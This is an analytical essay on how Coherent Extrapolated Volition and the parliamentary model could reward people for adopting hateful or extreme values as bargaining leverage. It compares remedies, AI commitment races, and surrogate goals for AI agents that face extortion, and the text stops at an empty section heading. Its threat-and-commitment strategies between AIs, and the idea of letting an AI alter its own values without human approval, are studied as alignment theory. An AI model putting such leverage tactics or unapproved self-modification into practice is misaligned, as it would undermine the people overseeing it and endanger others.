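The most obvious problem with hiding the rule is that CEV is meant to find what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, which would include the rule. Yudkowsky also hoped to ask the extrapolated people which extrapolation procedure they would want the AI to use, and they can't judge a procedure they have never seen.

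Defenders can reply that the AI should first find out what people want without telling them the rule for adding up their wishes. It would then show the rule to a second version of each person and ask whether they approve, without letting this answer alter the earlier ones. Leaving out this one fact would be a smaller departure from ideal-advisor theories than it sounds. Norlin notes that Rosati's criticisms apply only to advisors who know everything about their options, and that a theory could require only as much knowledge as the person is capable of having. The rule also differs from the contents of a refrigerator, because people can know whether they like forests without knowing how the AI will add up wishes.

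An idealized person might work out the rule anyway, since they would know the economics of bargaining and might recall that people had once debated a parliament. But being unsure of the rule would weaken the incentive. Suppose Ruth thinks the AI will use either the parliament with its pretended lottery or a real lottery with no bargaining. The redesign that helps her in the parliament would backfire in a real lottery. By the same arithmetic as before, she should stay kind unless she is at least about 72% sure of the parliament.

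But Ruth could commit herself in advance against every likely rule. Instead of simply wanting hell, she could acquire a wish for hell that applies only if the AI uses the parliament. Let s be a policy that assigns a set of values s(F) to each possible rule F. Ruth can choose s so that

u(F(s(F), w))

is as large as possible for every F, where u is her original values and w is everyone else's. She doesn't know which rule is the real one, but the AI does, and it will fill in the missing fact when it reads her values. She then does as well as if she had known the rule all along. This is updateless reasoning, because she chooses a whole policy before she has the information.

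Defenders could have the AI count only wishes about the future itself and ignore any condition that refers to the procedure. Ruth would then have to gamble again. Defenders could also prefer deletion, which doesn't depend on keeping anyone ignorant. It would remove Ruth's interest in gaining leverage, and so any reason to plan for different rules.

### What else deletion might remove

If strategy were deleted from the extrapolation, Ruth would know the rule and want the universe left wild, but she wouldn't care at all that hatred could keep most of it wild. In this respect she would be reasoning worse, though CEV is meant to show what people would want if they reasoned better. A defender of deletion can compare her to a juror, who may know that a guilty verdict will lead to a sentence she thinks is too harsh. We still expect the juror to decide only whether the defendant did it, and we don't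 think she reasons badly if she does.

The AI might also delete strategic reasoning that protects people from unfair terms. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. A responder who looks only at the current offer should accept one dollar out of ten. But if the proposer can predict the response, a policy of refusing low offers may get the responder a better one. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, agents who follow such theories refuse bad bargains in this game and resist simple forms of blackmail. If the AI removed such reasoning from the other 99 people in the parliament, a sincere fanatic could exploit them even more easily. Defenders can answer that delegates do the bargaining, so the AI could delete the reasoning from the person and still let the delegate refuse unfair offers.

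In 2004, Yudkowsky warned against adjusting the procedure to rule out results that its designers feared, because each addition makes mistakes more likely and might exclude something more sensible than it looked. The defender can reply that deletion doesn't favour any particular result. It removes an influence that the procedure itself introduced, much as a scientist might correct for the heat that a thermometer adds to a small sample.

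Some worries about a check are moral rather than strategic. Suppose Alice learns during the extrapolation that the contributors have a veto, and thinks that nobody should have this privilege. If the AI deletes every concern about the check, it will delete her objection along with Viktor's scheming. Yudkowsky argues that people who would seize power if they could, and think it is acceptable to act unilaterally, can't complain when the contributors do the same to them. But Alice doesn't think that, so his answer gives her no reason to withdraw her objection.

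A better reply is that the AI should keep her objection but stop it from affecting her other wishes. It could record that she opposes the veto and work out separately what she would want for artificial people if there were no veto. It would then have to distinguish her concern about fairness from any concern about winning, even if she had both.

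## Changing the rule so that extreme values gain nothing

Filters and deletion both require the AI to decide which of people's wishes and thoughts count. It wouldn't have to do this if strategic stances gained nothing. On this view, the parliament's builders should stop offering Ruth most of the universe for becoming hateful, rather than have an AI correct her. Yudkowsky took this view of the random-dictator baseline in his 2023 note on Arbital, where he rejected it without naming a replacement. People who write about CEV and bargaining have suggested several replacements, each of which removes the gain from some strategic stances.

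### Holding the lottery for real

The AI could actually hold the lottery and let one idealized person, drawn at random, decide everything. Random dictatorship is strategy-proof, so Ruth would gain nothing from hatred. Becoming stubborn wouldn't help her, because there would be no bargaining. Becoming indifferent to risk wouldn't help either, because the AI would consider only each person's favorite future.

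This works only if the AI also forbids deals. Ines and Sol would both rather have the mixed planet, worth 0.9 to each, than a coin toss between forest and ocean, worth 0.8. Their delegates would agree on the mixture before the toss if they could. But once delegates can make deals before the draw, the lottery becomes the baseline for bargaining again, and Ruth can use her hatred to extract concessions. Newberry and Ord base their preferred parliament on this kind of vote, which they call proportional chances voting, but their delegates bargain first. Without bargaining, Ines and Sol keep their values but still get only 0.8 each, the same as when both of them changed their values strategically.

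A real lottery also makes sincere fanatics more dangerous. In Yudkowsky's example, there would be an actual 1% chance of hell, and nobody could make a deal with the fanatic to prevent it. Bostrom had the parliament adopt the most popular option partly to avoid the drawbacks of real randomization. One fanatic among eight billion people would create a one in eight billion chance of hell, and that chance would grow in proportion to the number of fanatics.

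### Banning blackmail

Bostrom wanted to forbid blackmail among the delegates but had no full definition of it. A participant in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* wanted delegates to stand up for their side and extract concessions without dirty tricks or deceit. One possible reconstruction of this distinction is that each delegate must vote for whatever its person likes best if the talks fail, and may not threaten to vote for anything else.

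This definition allows hard bargaining, since any delegate may refuse an offer and vote for its person's favorite. It also rules out simple threats. Suppose the original, kind Ruth's delegate announces that it will vote for hell unless 80% of the universe stays wild. The AI checks Ruth's values, finds that she values hell at −100 and a wild universe at 1, and disallows the threat.

If Ruth has already redesigned herself, her delegate can make the same announcement and pass the same check, because hell is now her favorite outcome. Everything she did that looks like blackmail happened before the talks began, when there was no delegate to break the rule.

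The builders could try to catch her by checking each delegate's vote against the values its person had before learning the rule. But extrapolation is supposed to change people's favorites, often for good reasons. If someone had wanted revenge before learning the rule and later thought better of it, their delegate would still have to vote for revenge. To avoid this, the AI would have to decide which changes were improvements, so the ban on blackmail would become another filter on values.

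### Ignoring hostile wishes about other people

Cederborg thinks the problem is how the AI adopts preferences about individual people. Take an ordinary man called Steve (not the hater whom Ruth imitated). Billions of other people decide which preferences about Steve the AI adopts, and his own vote makes almost no difference. In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg suggests keeping the parliament but counting a preference about Steve only if it shows concern for his well-being or he would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule would protect everyone whose wishes the AI extrapolates.

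Ruth's wish for hell fails both conditions, because it shows no concern for the other 99 people and they wouldn't approve of it. The AI ignores it, and her delegate votes for the only other thing she wants, a wild universe. The others now have a 0.99 chance of heaven and face nothing terrible otherwise, so they won't give up more than 1% of the resources, and Ruth is back at 0.505.

The AI can apply the rule to people's final values, after they have finished extrapolating and rewriting themselves, so taking up an extreme value again doesn't defeat the rule. The AI doesn't need to know why Ruth wanted hell or when she started to want it. The rule also covers people like George, because his wish is about the heretics and shows no concern for them. A filter that looks for suffering would miss that wish.

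According to Cederborg, almost any common-sense reading of the two conditions would take away the fanatics' leverage. That is plausible for someone who wants heretics to suffer, but less clear for an inquisitor who wants to hurt them for their own good. New facts might change his mind if he believes that pain will save their souls, but may not if he simply thinks that a life with great suffering in it is a better life. Ruth could adopt the inquisitor's view to gain leverage, and the AI would need a theory of well-being to rule it out. The builders could require the affected person's approval in every case, but then a mother's hopes for her reckless son would count only if he agreed.

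The rule also fails to protect anyone outside the group whose wishes the AI is extrapolating. Ruth could come to want a galaxy full of artificial minds in agony. No such minds exist yet, so her wish isn't about anyone in the group. If the other 99 dread that galaxy as much as they dread hell, she can demand her 80% again. The builders could extend the rule to future minds, but those minds can't approve of anything yet, and an AI could design minds that would approve of whatever happened to them.

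The rule also does nothing about stances that aren't hostile, because it only lets the AI delete wishes about other people. Someone who becomes risk-neutral to get a larger share under Nash bargaining has no new wish of that kind. Ines, who wants forest, and Sol, who wants ocean, can each still gain by no longer caring about the mixture. When the AI equalized ranges, Ruth won by no longer caring whether the others went to heaven or hell, and the rule doesn't let the AI supply that missing wish.

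Ignoring wishes about others has a drawback even when nobody is strategic. The victim of an assault may want her attacker locked up, a wish he wouldn't approve of and that may show no concern for him. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out a more general problem in 1970, with an example about a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let his lewd neighbor enjoy it. The neighbor would like to read it, but would be even happier if the prude had to. If the AI ignores what each wants for the other, the neighbor gets the book, although both would have preferred the prude to read it. Cederborg's second condition could prevent this, since the prude could approve of the neighbor's wish about him. Cederborg considers such a rule necessary for safety but far from sufficient.

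### Allowing only what leaves nobody worse off

David Dalrymple, an AI researcher who writes as davidad, suggested restricting the options instead of the wishes. The random-dictator baseline would remain, but the imagined dictator could choose only futures in which nobody is worse off than they would be in a world without superintelligence (Pareto improvements on that world). Hell for 99 people isn't one of these, so nobody's delegate could vote for it.

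In *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, Cederborg argues that with billions of people, no option would be permitted. His example is a believer who would rather have no AI than one that lets heretics go unpunished. This believer and a single heretic who refuses to be punished are enough to rule out even an AI that does nothing, because it would leave the heretic unpunished.

The commenter who debated this with Cederborg replied with an example about cake. Nine heretics and one fanatic each have a cake, and a machine can make 20 more. Each heretic cares only about getting cake and avoiding torture. The fanatic gains one unit for each cake he gets and loses one for each cake a heretic gets. If he gets 11 new cakes and the heretics get one each, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1. The commenter argued that changes that benefit everyone exist whenever the gains from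 an agreement outweigh people's desire to see one another do badly, and that the gains probably do outweigh it for real fanatics and heretics, since they already trade.

The two examples differ because enough cake will compensate the fanatic, but nothing will compensate Cederborg's believer for living under an unethical AI. The commenter came to accept that the believer example defeats Dalrymple's proposal, and suggested comparing each option with a world where the AI exists but does nothing, so that the believer couldn't object to the AI's existence. Cederborg answered with a second believer, who doesn't think an AI that never acts is in charge of anything, but who would object as soon as it acted without punishing heretics. The commenter found this example less convincing, but also cited survey results in which over 16% of people agreed that they would like to make some others suffer even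 if it meant joining them in hell.

The AI could ignore spiteful objections when it checks whether anyone is worse off. Cederborg thought this would fail too, and imagined two men who hate nobody. Builders in ancient Egypt pulled down one temple and used its stones for another, which was later destroyed as well. Intef believes that anyone who can rebuild the older temple from those stones must do so, and Ahmose believes the same about the newer one. If each man would rather have no AI than one that neglects the duty he believes in, the AI again has no permitted action.

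Cederborg seems to be right that giving everyone on Earth a literal veto would leave few or no options. The AI would then presumably do nothing, which is safer than creating hell but would not protect people from other threats.

Suppose, though, that everyone does have a price. The rule then rewards people for raising theirs. In the cake example, let the fanatic lose k units for each cake the heretics get. If they get x of the 20 cakes and he gets the rest, he is no worse off as long as

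(20 − x) − kx ≥ 0, so x ≤ 20/(1 + k).

The heretics can have at most 10 of the 20 cakes if k = 1, and at most 4 if k = 4. So a man who at first cared only about his own cake could secure at least 16 by learning to resent everyone else's.

Ruth could gain bargaining power even without resentment. Suppose everyone, including her, values a world without the AI at 0, because they expect somebody else to build one that kills everyone and uses up the universe. Ruth could come to regard any future with less than 80% of the universe wild as worse than a world without the AI. The permitted futures would then all be at least 80% wild, and she would get at least 0.9 by her original values, as much as her hatred got her in the original parliament. Cederborg similarly predicted that in groups small enough for some options to survive, the people who were only just possible to bribe would dominate the outcome.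 But if two people each insisted on 80% of the universe for different uses, there would again be no options.

### Paying people less for threats

Economists have also looked for fair ways to settle conflicts between people who could hurt each other. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes a rule for two people who can make binding agreements and pay each other. Its example has two hot-dog vendors, here called Mia and Leo. There are 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. Mia makes $3 per customer and Leo makes $1, and if they go to the same place they split the customers equally. The table gives Mia's profit first, then Leo's.

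| | Leo at the airport | Leo at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Mia at the airport | $120, $40 | $240, $200 |
| Mia at the beach | $600, $80 | $300, $100 |

If they don't cooperate, both will go to the beach and make $400 between them. If Leo goes to the airport instead, they make $680, but he will want to be paid for it. To find a fair payment, Kalai and Kalai split the game into two imaginary ones. In the cooperative game, each player scores half of their combined profit, so each can score at most $340. In the competitive game, each scores half of their lead over the other. Both do best in this game by going to the beach, where Mia makes $200 more than Leo, so she scores $100 and he scores −$100. Adding the two scores gives Mia $440 and Leo $240. To get these amounts in the real game, Mia goes to the beach, Leo goes to the airport, and she pays him $160.

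This result is called the CoCo value, for "cooperative-competitive". Kalai and Kalai show that several older solutions by Nash and others agree with it when people can pay each other and care only about their expected money. They also derive it from five axioms, including that an extra option never makes a player worse off.

Threats affect the outcome through the competitive game. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor points out that the CoCo value rewards people for inventing nastier ways to hurt each other. If you gain an option that you don't care about but your opponent would pay $1,000 to avoid, you can demand $500 for not using it. Suppose Leo gets a device that can do $200 of damage to Mia's business, and he dislikes using it as much as he would dislike losing $1. In the competitive game he uses it anyway, because it hurts Mia much more than it hurts him.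 Her score falls from 100 to 0.5, and Leo's share rises from $240 to $339.50.

Diffractor blames the axiom about additional options, because an additional option can reasonably leave someone worse off. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes that the other will swerve. Any sensible opponent will swerve for a car that never had a steering wheel, but if the car does have one, the opponent can demand that its driver swerve some of the time.

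The post's first alternative is to base the payment on what each player would really do if the talks failed. This fallback has to be an equilibrium, where neither player could do better by changing course alone, and the players split any further gains equally. Leo dislikes using the device, so he wouldn't use it if the talks failed. Both players would go to the beach, where Leo would make $100 and the other player $300. Splitting the remaining $280 equally gives Leo $240, the same as if he had no device. Diffractor notes that a game may have several equilibria, and that it isn't clear how to extend the idea to more than two players.

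This fallback has a worse problem for idealized people. A commenter on the post observed that it gives players an extra incentive to change their preferences before they bargain, but didn't think this was a strong objection, since the scheme doesn't reward honesty anyway. Suppose Leo comes to enjoy using the device as much as he would enjoy gaining $1, so that he really would use it. The fallback is then worth $100 to Mia and $101 to him, and half of the remaining $479 brings his share to $340.50. He has gained $100.50 by changing his feelings about the device by $2.

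Diffractor later proposed another solution, the ROSE value (short for "random-order surplus extraction"). For two players, it averages the results of two imaginary games in which one player moves first and the other responds selfishly. If Mia moves first, she takes the beach. Leo could make $100 by joining her, so she pays him $20 to go to the airport, where he makes $80, and she keeps $580. If Leo moves first, he takes the beach. Mia could make $300 by joining him, so he could pay her $60 to go to the airport and keep $140. Mia then offers to guarantee him that $140 if they choose the most profitable arrangement instead, which leaves her with $540. The averages are $560 for Mia and $120 for Leo.

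Leo's device doesn't help him here. If he moves first and uses it, their combined profit falls by $200, but so does the amount Mia could make without his help, which means he can extract no more from her than before. Diffractor proved more generally that, for any number of players, the ROSE value doesn't change if everyone gains the ability to destroy other people's payoffs at no cost to themselves. Diffractor also proved that nobody gets less than they could guarantee by themselves, that the total is as large as possible, and that small changes in what people want have only small effects.

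Some threats still work. For example, Leo would gain from a device that damaged Mia's business only when she made choices he disliked. Diffractor later reported finding a solution that avoided this problem, though it still needed much work. Also, no one had proved that a ROSE solution always exists when people can't pay each other.

These results are for people whose values are fixed, so they don't show what happens when Leo can change his. The next table applies the three rules to his case.

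| Leo's share | No device | Dislikes using it ($1) | Enjoys using it ($1) | Enjoys using it ($150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCo value | $240 | $339.50 | $340.50 | $415 |
| Equilibrium fallback | $240 | $240 | $340.50 | $415 |
| ROSE value | $120 | $120 | $121 | $270 |

Leo never uses the device, because Mia would lose more than he would enjoy. So by his original values, all the extra money is pure gain. The ROSE value pays him only as much as he would enjoy doing the damage, rather than rewarding him for how much it would hurt Mia. That is a large improvement if people's pleasures are fixed or can change only slightly. But an idealized Leo could choose to enjoy using the device as much as gaining $199, and his share would rise to $319.

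Leo could also gain without wanting to hurt anyone. If he came to dislike the airport so much that he would give up $100 to avoid it, he would get $100 more under the ROSE value for going there.

### Letting the majority decide

A small minority would lose all its leverage if the AI did whatever most people preferred. In the parliament of 100, the other 99 would vote for heaven, and it wouldn't matter what Ruth wanted or threatened. Many voting rules satisfy the Condorcet criterion, which means that an option wins if it would beat every other option in a one-on-one vote.

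Cederborg objects in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that the majority could do anything it liked. Suppose 51% of people agree about everything and think it would be slightly nice if the AI hurt the other 49% as much as possible. Hurting them beats every alternative by 51 to 49, so any rule that meets the criterion must choose it, however little the majority cares. A narrow majority in an ordinary country would have to consider the courts, the constitution and the risk of civil war. Cederborg points out that people who barely cared about persecuting a minority wouldn't risk a war for it, but with a powerful AI on their side they would face no risk.

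Majority rule also causes problems when nobody is malicious, because it ignores how strongly people feel. A participant in the *Polymath-style attack* discussion imagined a choice between A and B where one side thinks A is vastly worse and a slightly larger side thinks A is a tiny bit better. The larger side gets A. Vegans would be outvoted in the same way, however strongly they felt, and would lose the protection that the parliament was supposed to give them.

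Under majority rule, people can still gain by changing their values, but they have to do it together. Suppose 100 people would otherwise share the universe equally, with 1% each. If 51 of them form a bloc and divide everything among themselves, each gets almost 2%. Alliances like this are usually unstable, because the 49 people left out can offer two members 3% each to switch sides. But if all 51 have changed their values so that they sincerely want only this division, no offer will tempt them. People who could modify themselves would have a reason to join such a bloc quickly, before others formed one without them.

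### What each remedy stops

The table compares the six remedies, with the ROSE value standing for the bargaining rules designed to resist threats.

| Remedy | Hatred adopted before the talks | Threats made during the talks | Stubbornness or indifference | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real lottery with no deals | Gains nothing | Gain nothing | Gains nothing | No compromises, and a fanatic might decide everything |
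| Ban on blackmail | Pays | Blocked | Pays | Someone has to define blackmail |
| Cederborg's rule on wishes about others | Blocked if it targets someone in the group | Depends on how delegates may vote | Pays | The AI ignores some reasonable wishes |
| Pareto improvements only | Wanting hell gains nothing, but resenting others' gains pays | Threats of harm gain nothing | Stubbornness pays | There may be no permitted options |
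| ROSE value | Pays as much as the person would enjoy the harm | Only conditional threats pay | Stubbornness pays | People need a way to pay each other |
| Majority rule | Gains nothing for one person | Gain nothing for one person | Pays for a bloc of 51% | The majority can do anything to everyone else |

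## The view that rational agents would hold back

None of these remedies stops every strategic stance, so some reward for adopting one may always remain. The last of the four replies is that idealized people would not pursue this reward even if it remains. Ruth wins most of the universe only if nobody else tries the same thing. Other people can reason the same way, and if several become hateful at once, they may all lose. People who knew everything and reasoned well would foresee this, so perhaps they would leave their values alone.

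### When two people become hateful

Adding a second unusual person to the 1% case shows how far this is true (the extension is a reconstruction). Amir is as kind as Ruth, but he would like the universe beyond Earth filled with telescopes. That is worth 1 to him, any other harmless use is worth 0.5, and hell is worth −100. Ruth feels the same way about wilderness. The other 98 people get nothing from either project. If nobody changes their values, Ruth and Amir can each expect 0.505.

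Suppose both now redesign themselves as Ruth did before, so that each wants hell for everyone else but would settle for 80% of the resources. If the talks fail, an ordinary person can expect

0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.02,

compared with −0.01 when there was only one such person. The 98 are more desperate for a deal than ever. But Ruth is now among the people Amir wants in hell. If she still dreads that at −100, her own baseline is

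0.01 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.99,

and she would accept any harmless future, even one with no wilderness in it. Amir's threat has wiped out her demand, and hers has wiped out his.

A careful Ruth would anticipate this and get rid of both her kindness and her fear of Amir's hell. If Amir does the same, each insists on 80% of the resources, and no harmless deal can satisfy both.

The outcome depends on whether the lottery is real. If it is, a breakdown brings a 2% chance of hell, and the original Ruth and Amir would each value a breakdown at 0.98 × 0.5 − 0.02 × 100 = −1.51. The table lists Ruth's result first and then Amir's, both measured by their original values. It assumes that if only one of them becomes hateful, that person gets exactly 80%.

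| | Amir stays kind | Amir becomes hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth stays kind | 0.505, 0.505 | 0.5, 0.9 |
| Ruth becomes hateful | 0.9, 0.5 | −1.51, −1.51 |

This is a game of chicken in which staying kind is the equivalent of swerving. In two of its equilibria, one of them becomes hateful and the other stays kind. In the third, each becomes hateful with a probability of about 16%, so both do about 2.7% of the time. Each can then expect about 0.504, slightly less than if neither had been able to change, so competition can eliminate the whole gain. But mutual restraint isn't an equilibrium, because if Ruth is sure that Amir will stay kind, she does better by becoming hateful.

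Hatred looks safer under the parliament's pretended lottery, because a breakdown would still leave Ruth with 0.5, the same as if she had given way to Amir. Becoming hateful could never leave her worse off than staying kind, and would leave her much better off if Amir stayed kind.

However, delegates who have to take the lottery seriously might not let the talks break down. They would all prefer a plan that splits the resources between wilderness and telescopes and adds a chance of about 0.76% of hell, half of it Ruth's version and half Amir's. That chance is just enough to bring both hateful people up to their baselines, and the plan gives the 98 about −0.76 instead of −1.02. If every delegate voted for the plan, the AI would carry it out, with a real chance of hell. The original Ruth would value this at about −0.02, so she would again have something to fear from a clash.

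### Reasons to stay kind

Gauthier, who disagreed with Parfit about rational irrationality, gave the best-known argument that self-interest favours restraint. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he described "constrained maximizers", who cooperate only with people of the same disposition and keep to fair terms with them even when they could gain by breaking them. As long as people can tell each other's dispositions reasonably well, constrained maximizers get into profitable ventures that exclude opportunists. Gauthier also bars bargainers from improving their own position by making others worse off than if the two sides had never met. Adopting a wish for hell to gain leverage breaks this rule, so constrained maximizers would refuse to deal with the new Ruth.

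An AI that reads minds should suit this argument, because nobody could fake the right disposition. But exclusion hurts Gauthier's opportunists because they need other people's help, and Ruth hardly needs it, since the AI will do the work whether or not anyone cooperates with her. If the lottery is a pretence and everyone refuses to bargain with her, she gets 0.5 instead of 0.505. If the lottery is real, she would lose far more by being excluded, but the people excluding her would have to accept a 1% chance of hell.

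Gauthier also asks people to keep terms they would have agreed to in an imaginary bargain. Ruth may well ask why those terms should bind her. She would have signed many contracts in other circumstances, and she has no reason to honour most of them.

A more direct way to restrain Ruth is to make sure she knows that nobody will give in. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* observes that someone who makes this kind of threat picks a fallback they don't like only because they expect the other side to give in. If talks sometimes failed, they would wish they had committed to something else. If Ruth knows in advance that the others will refuse her whatever she becomes, she has no reason to become hateful, and the others lose nothing by adopting this policy because they never have to carry it out.

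The policy has to be in place before Ruth changes, and it has to bind the delegates, who would otherwise compare the −0.01 they expect from a breakdown with whatever Ruth is offering, and give in. It also does not deter a sincere fanatic, who wants hell whether or not anyone makes concessions. A commenter on the same post showed that the reasoning for never giving in to threats also supports never withdrawing them. In a game of chicken, an agent who is free to choose any policy can choose never to swerve, and that is the best choice if it makes the other driver swerve. If both drivers follow this reasoning, they crash.

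Ruth might hold back even if nobody else has a policy, because Amir is similar to her. If they reason in the same way from the same information, they will reach the same decision. Each then has to compare only two outcomes, both staying kind (0.505) and both becoming hateful (−1.51). The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter called agents who reason like this "superrational". Many decision theorists reject the argument because Ruth's decision doesn't cause Amir's.

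Even if they are wrong, the argument doesn't lead to complete restraint. Similar reasoners can each randomize privately, as long as they choose the same odds. If Ruth and Amir each become hateful with a probability of 8%, each can expect about 0.521, which is more than 0.505. If they can both see the same coin toss, they do better still by using it to choose which of them becomes hateful, which gives each an expected (0.9 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.7. The other 98 people would bear the loss. They are already getting nearly everything they want, so they have little reason to become hateful, and Ruth can't infer much about their choices from her own.

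The argument from similarity works much better for Ines and Sol. Any change of values lowers their average from 0.9 to 0.8, so they can't do better than holding back by tossing a coin.

### Races to commit

Whether anyone holds back may depend on who decides first. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats themselves. Among such agents, whoever commits first can largely control what the others do. In the game between Ruth and Amir, once Amir learns that Ruth is irreversibly hateful, he can choose only between 0.5 and −1.51, so he stays kind.

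For Kokotajlo, whether an agent commits "first" depends on which commitments it already knows about when it makes its own, not on clock time. This gives every agent a reason to commit before finding out what others have done, because finding out may leave it with no good option except surrender. One objection is that intelligent agents would see the danger and wait. Kokotajlo replies that agents would weigh the benefit of thinking longer against the benefit of committing sooner, and would therefore commit with less thought than would be best for the group.

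In his main example, two AIs separately resolve to punish bullies but define bullying differently. One punishes anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution gives them, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could hope for. When they meet years later, these commitments lock them into a war. A small difference between the definitions can be enough. In the earlier case of the risk-averse man, the Nash solution gave him 1/3 of the good, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution would give him about 0.38.

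The Center on Long-Term Risk, in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (2026), describes a similar failure between AIs that can bind their successors. Two AIs each lock in a demand for 60% of some resource before either can check what the other has done. Each could instead promise to back down if the demands clash. But an AI that makes this promise gives the other a reason to demand a lot, so both might prefer to commit unconditionally.

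Kokotajlo says he holds his claims weakly and isn't certain that the problem is a big one. It is unclear whether idealized people could get into a race at all. If they came to know everything at once, nobody could commit in ignorance, though each person's best choice would still depend on everyone else's. But Yudkowsky's 2004 essay describes years of thinking and growing up. In those years, someone might learn the aggregation rule and become able to rewrite their values well before they understood what others were going to do. If the AI let people keep whatever they locked in at that stage, they would be in a race to commit first.

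### Making a clash less terrible

If the builders can't prevent clashes, they might be able to make them less harmful. A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how parties bargain that leaves all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 for people who send delegates to play a game and can't assign probabilities to how the delegates will play. The parties don't have to agree on what deal is fair, whereas Kokotajlo's two AIs go to war because they disagree about that.

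A surrogate goal is one kind of safe Pareto improvement. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) describes an AI agent that has an asset someone else wants to extort. Its owner gives it the additional goal of preventing some harmless event. The agent cares about this event exactly as much as about the harm that people would ordinarily threaten, and responds to both threats in the same way. An extortionist can then get just as much by threatening the harmless event, and the owner loses little if the threat is carried out.

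In the parliament, everyone could have their delegates dread a universe full of grey paint as much as they dread hell. The paint would hurt nobody but would use up all the resources, so suppose everyone's original self values it at 0. Ruth could then get her 80% by wanting paint instead of hell. Her original self prefers this, because a clash with Amir would be worth 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49 to her instead of −1.51.

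But that also makes her much less afraid of a clash. In the equilibrium where both take chances, a real lottery raises the probability that Ruth and Amir each adopt an extreme value from about 16% to about 98%. The other 98 people still benefit overall, with their expected result by their original values rising from about 0.71 to about 0.94, because hell is no longer possible and Ruth and Amir now block each other's demands nearly every time. If Amir weren't there, the paint wouldn't stop Ruth from taking 80% of the universe.

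The incentive survives because surrogate goals leave bargaining power unchanged. According to the 2026 study, one advantage of surrogate goals over a policy of never giving in is that they don't harm the person making the threat. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes an approach that keeps the incentives the same by design. The parties first commit to turning each result of a token game into something better for everyone than the real conflict would have produced. They then play the game, which has the same strategic structure as the real conflict, so they should expect to make the same moves.

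*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni et al., 2024) studies agents that bargain through programs that can read one another. A program can make its usual demands and then renegotiate if they lead to conflict. It proposes an outcome that is better for both sides and accepts it if the other program proposes the same one. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two agents demand 50% and 80% of the say over a successor's values, and the clash would normally set off a doomsday device. With renegotiation, both agents still try to seize power, but neither uses the device.

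Under certain conditions, DiGiovanni and colleagues' version leaves no agent worse off than if it had given in completely. If Ruth and Amir built into their redesigns that same guarantee, measured by their original values, each would get at least 0.5 from a clash. Becoming hateful would then never do worse than staying kind, so fear of a clash would no longer restrain anyone.

The Center on Long-Term Risk recognizes this danger and compares it to moral hazard, where insured people take more risks. It expects that agents will agree to a safe Pareto improvement only if agreeing doesn't encourage the other side to demand more. It is considering two versions of this condition. In one, a party's demands must not depend on whether the other side actually takes part, and in the other, they must not depend on whether the party expects the other side to take part. Which version agents would insist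 on is an open question.

Surrogate goals also conflict with some of the other replies. A dread of grey paint is a value adopted for its effect on bargaining, so an AI that deleted every strategic stance would delete it too. The Center on Long-Term Risk makes a similar point about developers who forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, and suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI can't reach any humans.

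### When distorted preferences pay

Economists have studied whether people with distorted preferences do better than people who pursue their own payoffs. Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, proved that in almost every game in a broad class, and for almost every kind of distortion, some amount of it benefits the person who has it. A slight distortion moves someone only slightly away from their best action, which barely lowers their payoff. But other players can see the distortion and respond to it, and that response usually has a larger effect.

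In one of their examples, a player who chooses x against an opponent's y earns

(a − by − x) × x.

When a = 10 and b = 1/2, two clear-headed players each choose x = 4 and earn 16. If one becomes overconfident and overestimates the return on each unit of x by about 0.54, she chooses about 4.29 and her opponent cuts back to 3.93. She then earns 16.07, more than before, while her opponent earns 15.43. If both are overconfident by about 0.53, the level reached in the evolutionary model, each earns only about 15.5, less than if both were clear-headed.

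The theorem supports the idea that people can benefit from choosing their values, and according to the paper it also covers people who hire delegates with different preferences from their own. It doesn't cover Ruth, because it applies to small distortions in games where actions vary continuously, while she goes from dreading hell to wanting it. The paper also measures the benefit against an opponent who hasn't changed. The theorem doesn't establish which direction of distortion is beneficial. In games where a little spite helps, a little altruism hurts, but in other games the altruist gains.

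Other players have to see the distortion, at least roughly. In *Evolution of Preferences*, Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007) modelled a population whose members meet in random pairs to play a game. Their preferences determine how they play, but their actual payoffs determine which preferences spread. When nobody can see anyone else's preferences, every stable outcome is an equilibrium of the original game, as if people had pursued their payoffs, but every stable outcome is efficient when preferences are visible.

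If an AI reads idealized people's minds and bargains based on what it finds, they are in the visible case, so Ruth could gain from changing her values. But the efficiency result offers some hope for restraint. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* explains how wasteful behaviour can die out. Newcomers copy the wasteful majority when they meet its members but cooperate with one another, so they do better and spread. The paper also notes that this flexible behaviour is harder to learn and carry out, which might stop it from evolving, though the difficulty would probably matter little to an idealized person.

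Hateful types die out in these models because they do badly over many meetings, but people in CEV negotiate once, so it is harder to see what would take the place of evolution. They could imagine the many meetings and learn from them, but they would still need a reason to act on the lesson. Efficiency also wouldn't necessarily protect bystanders, because if we count only Ruth and Amir, the total is highest when one of them becomes hateful.

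### Experiments with people and language models

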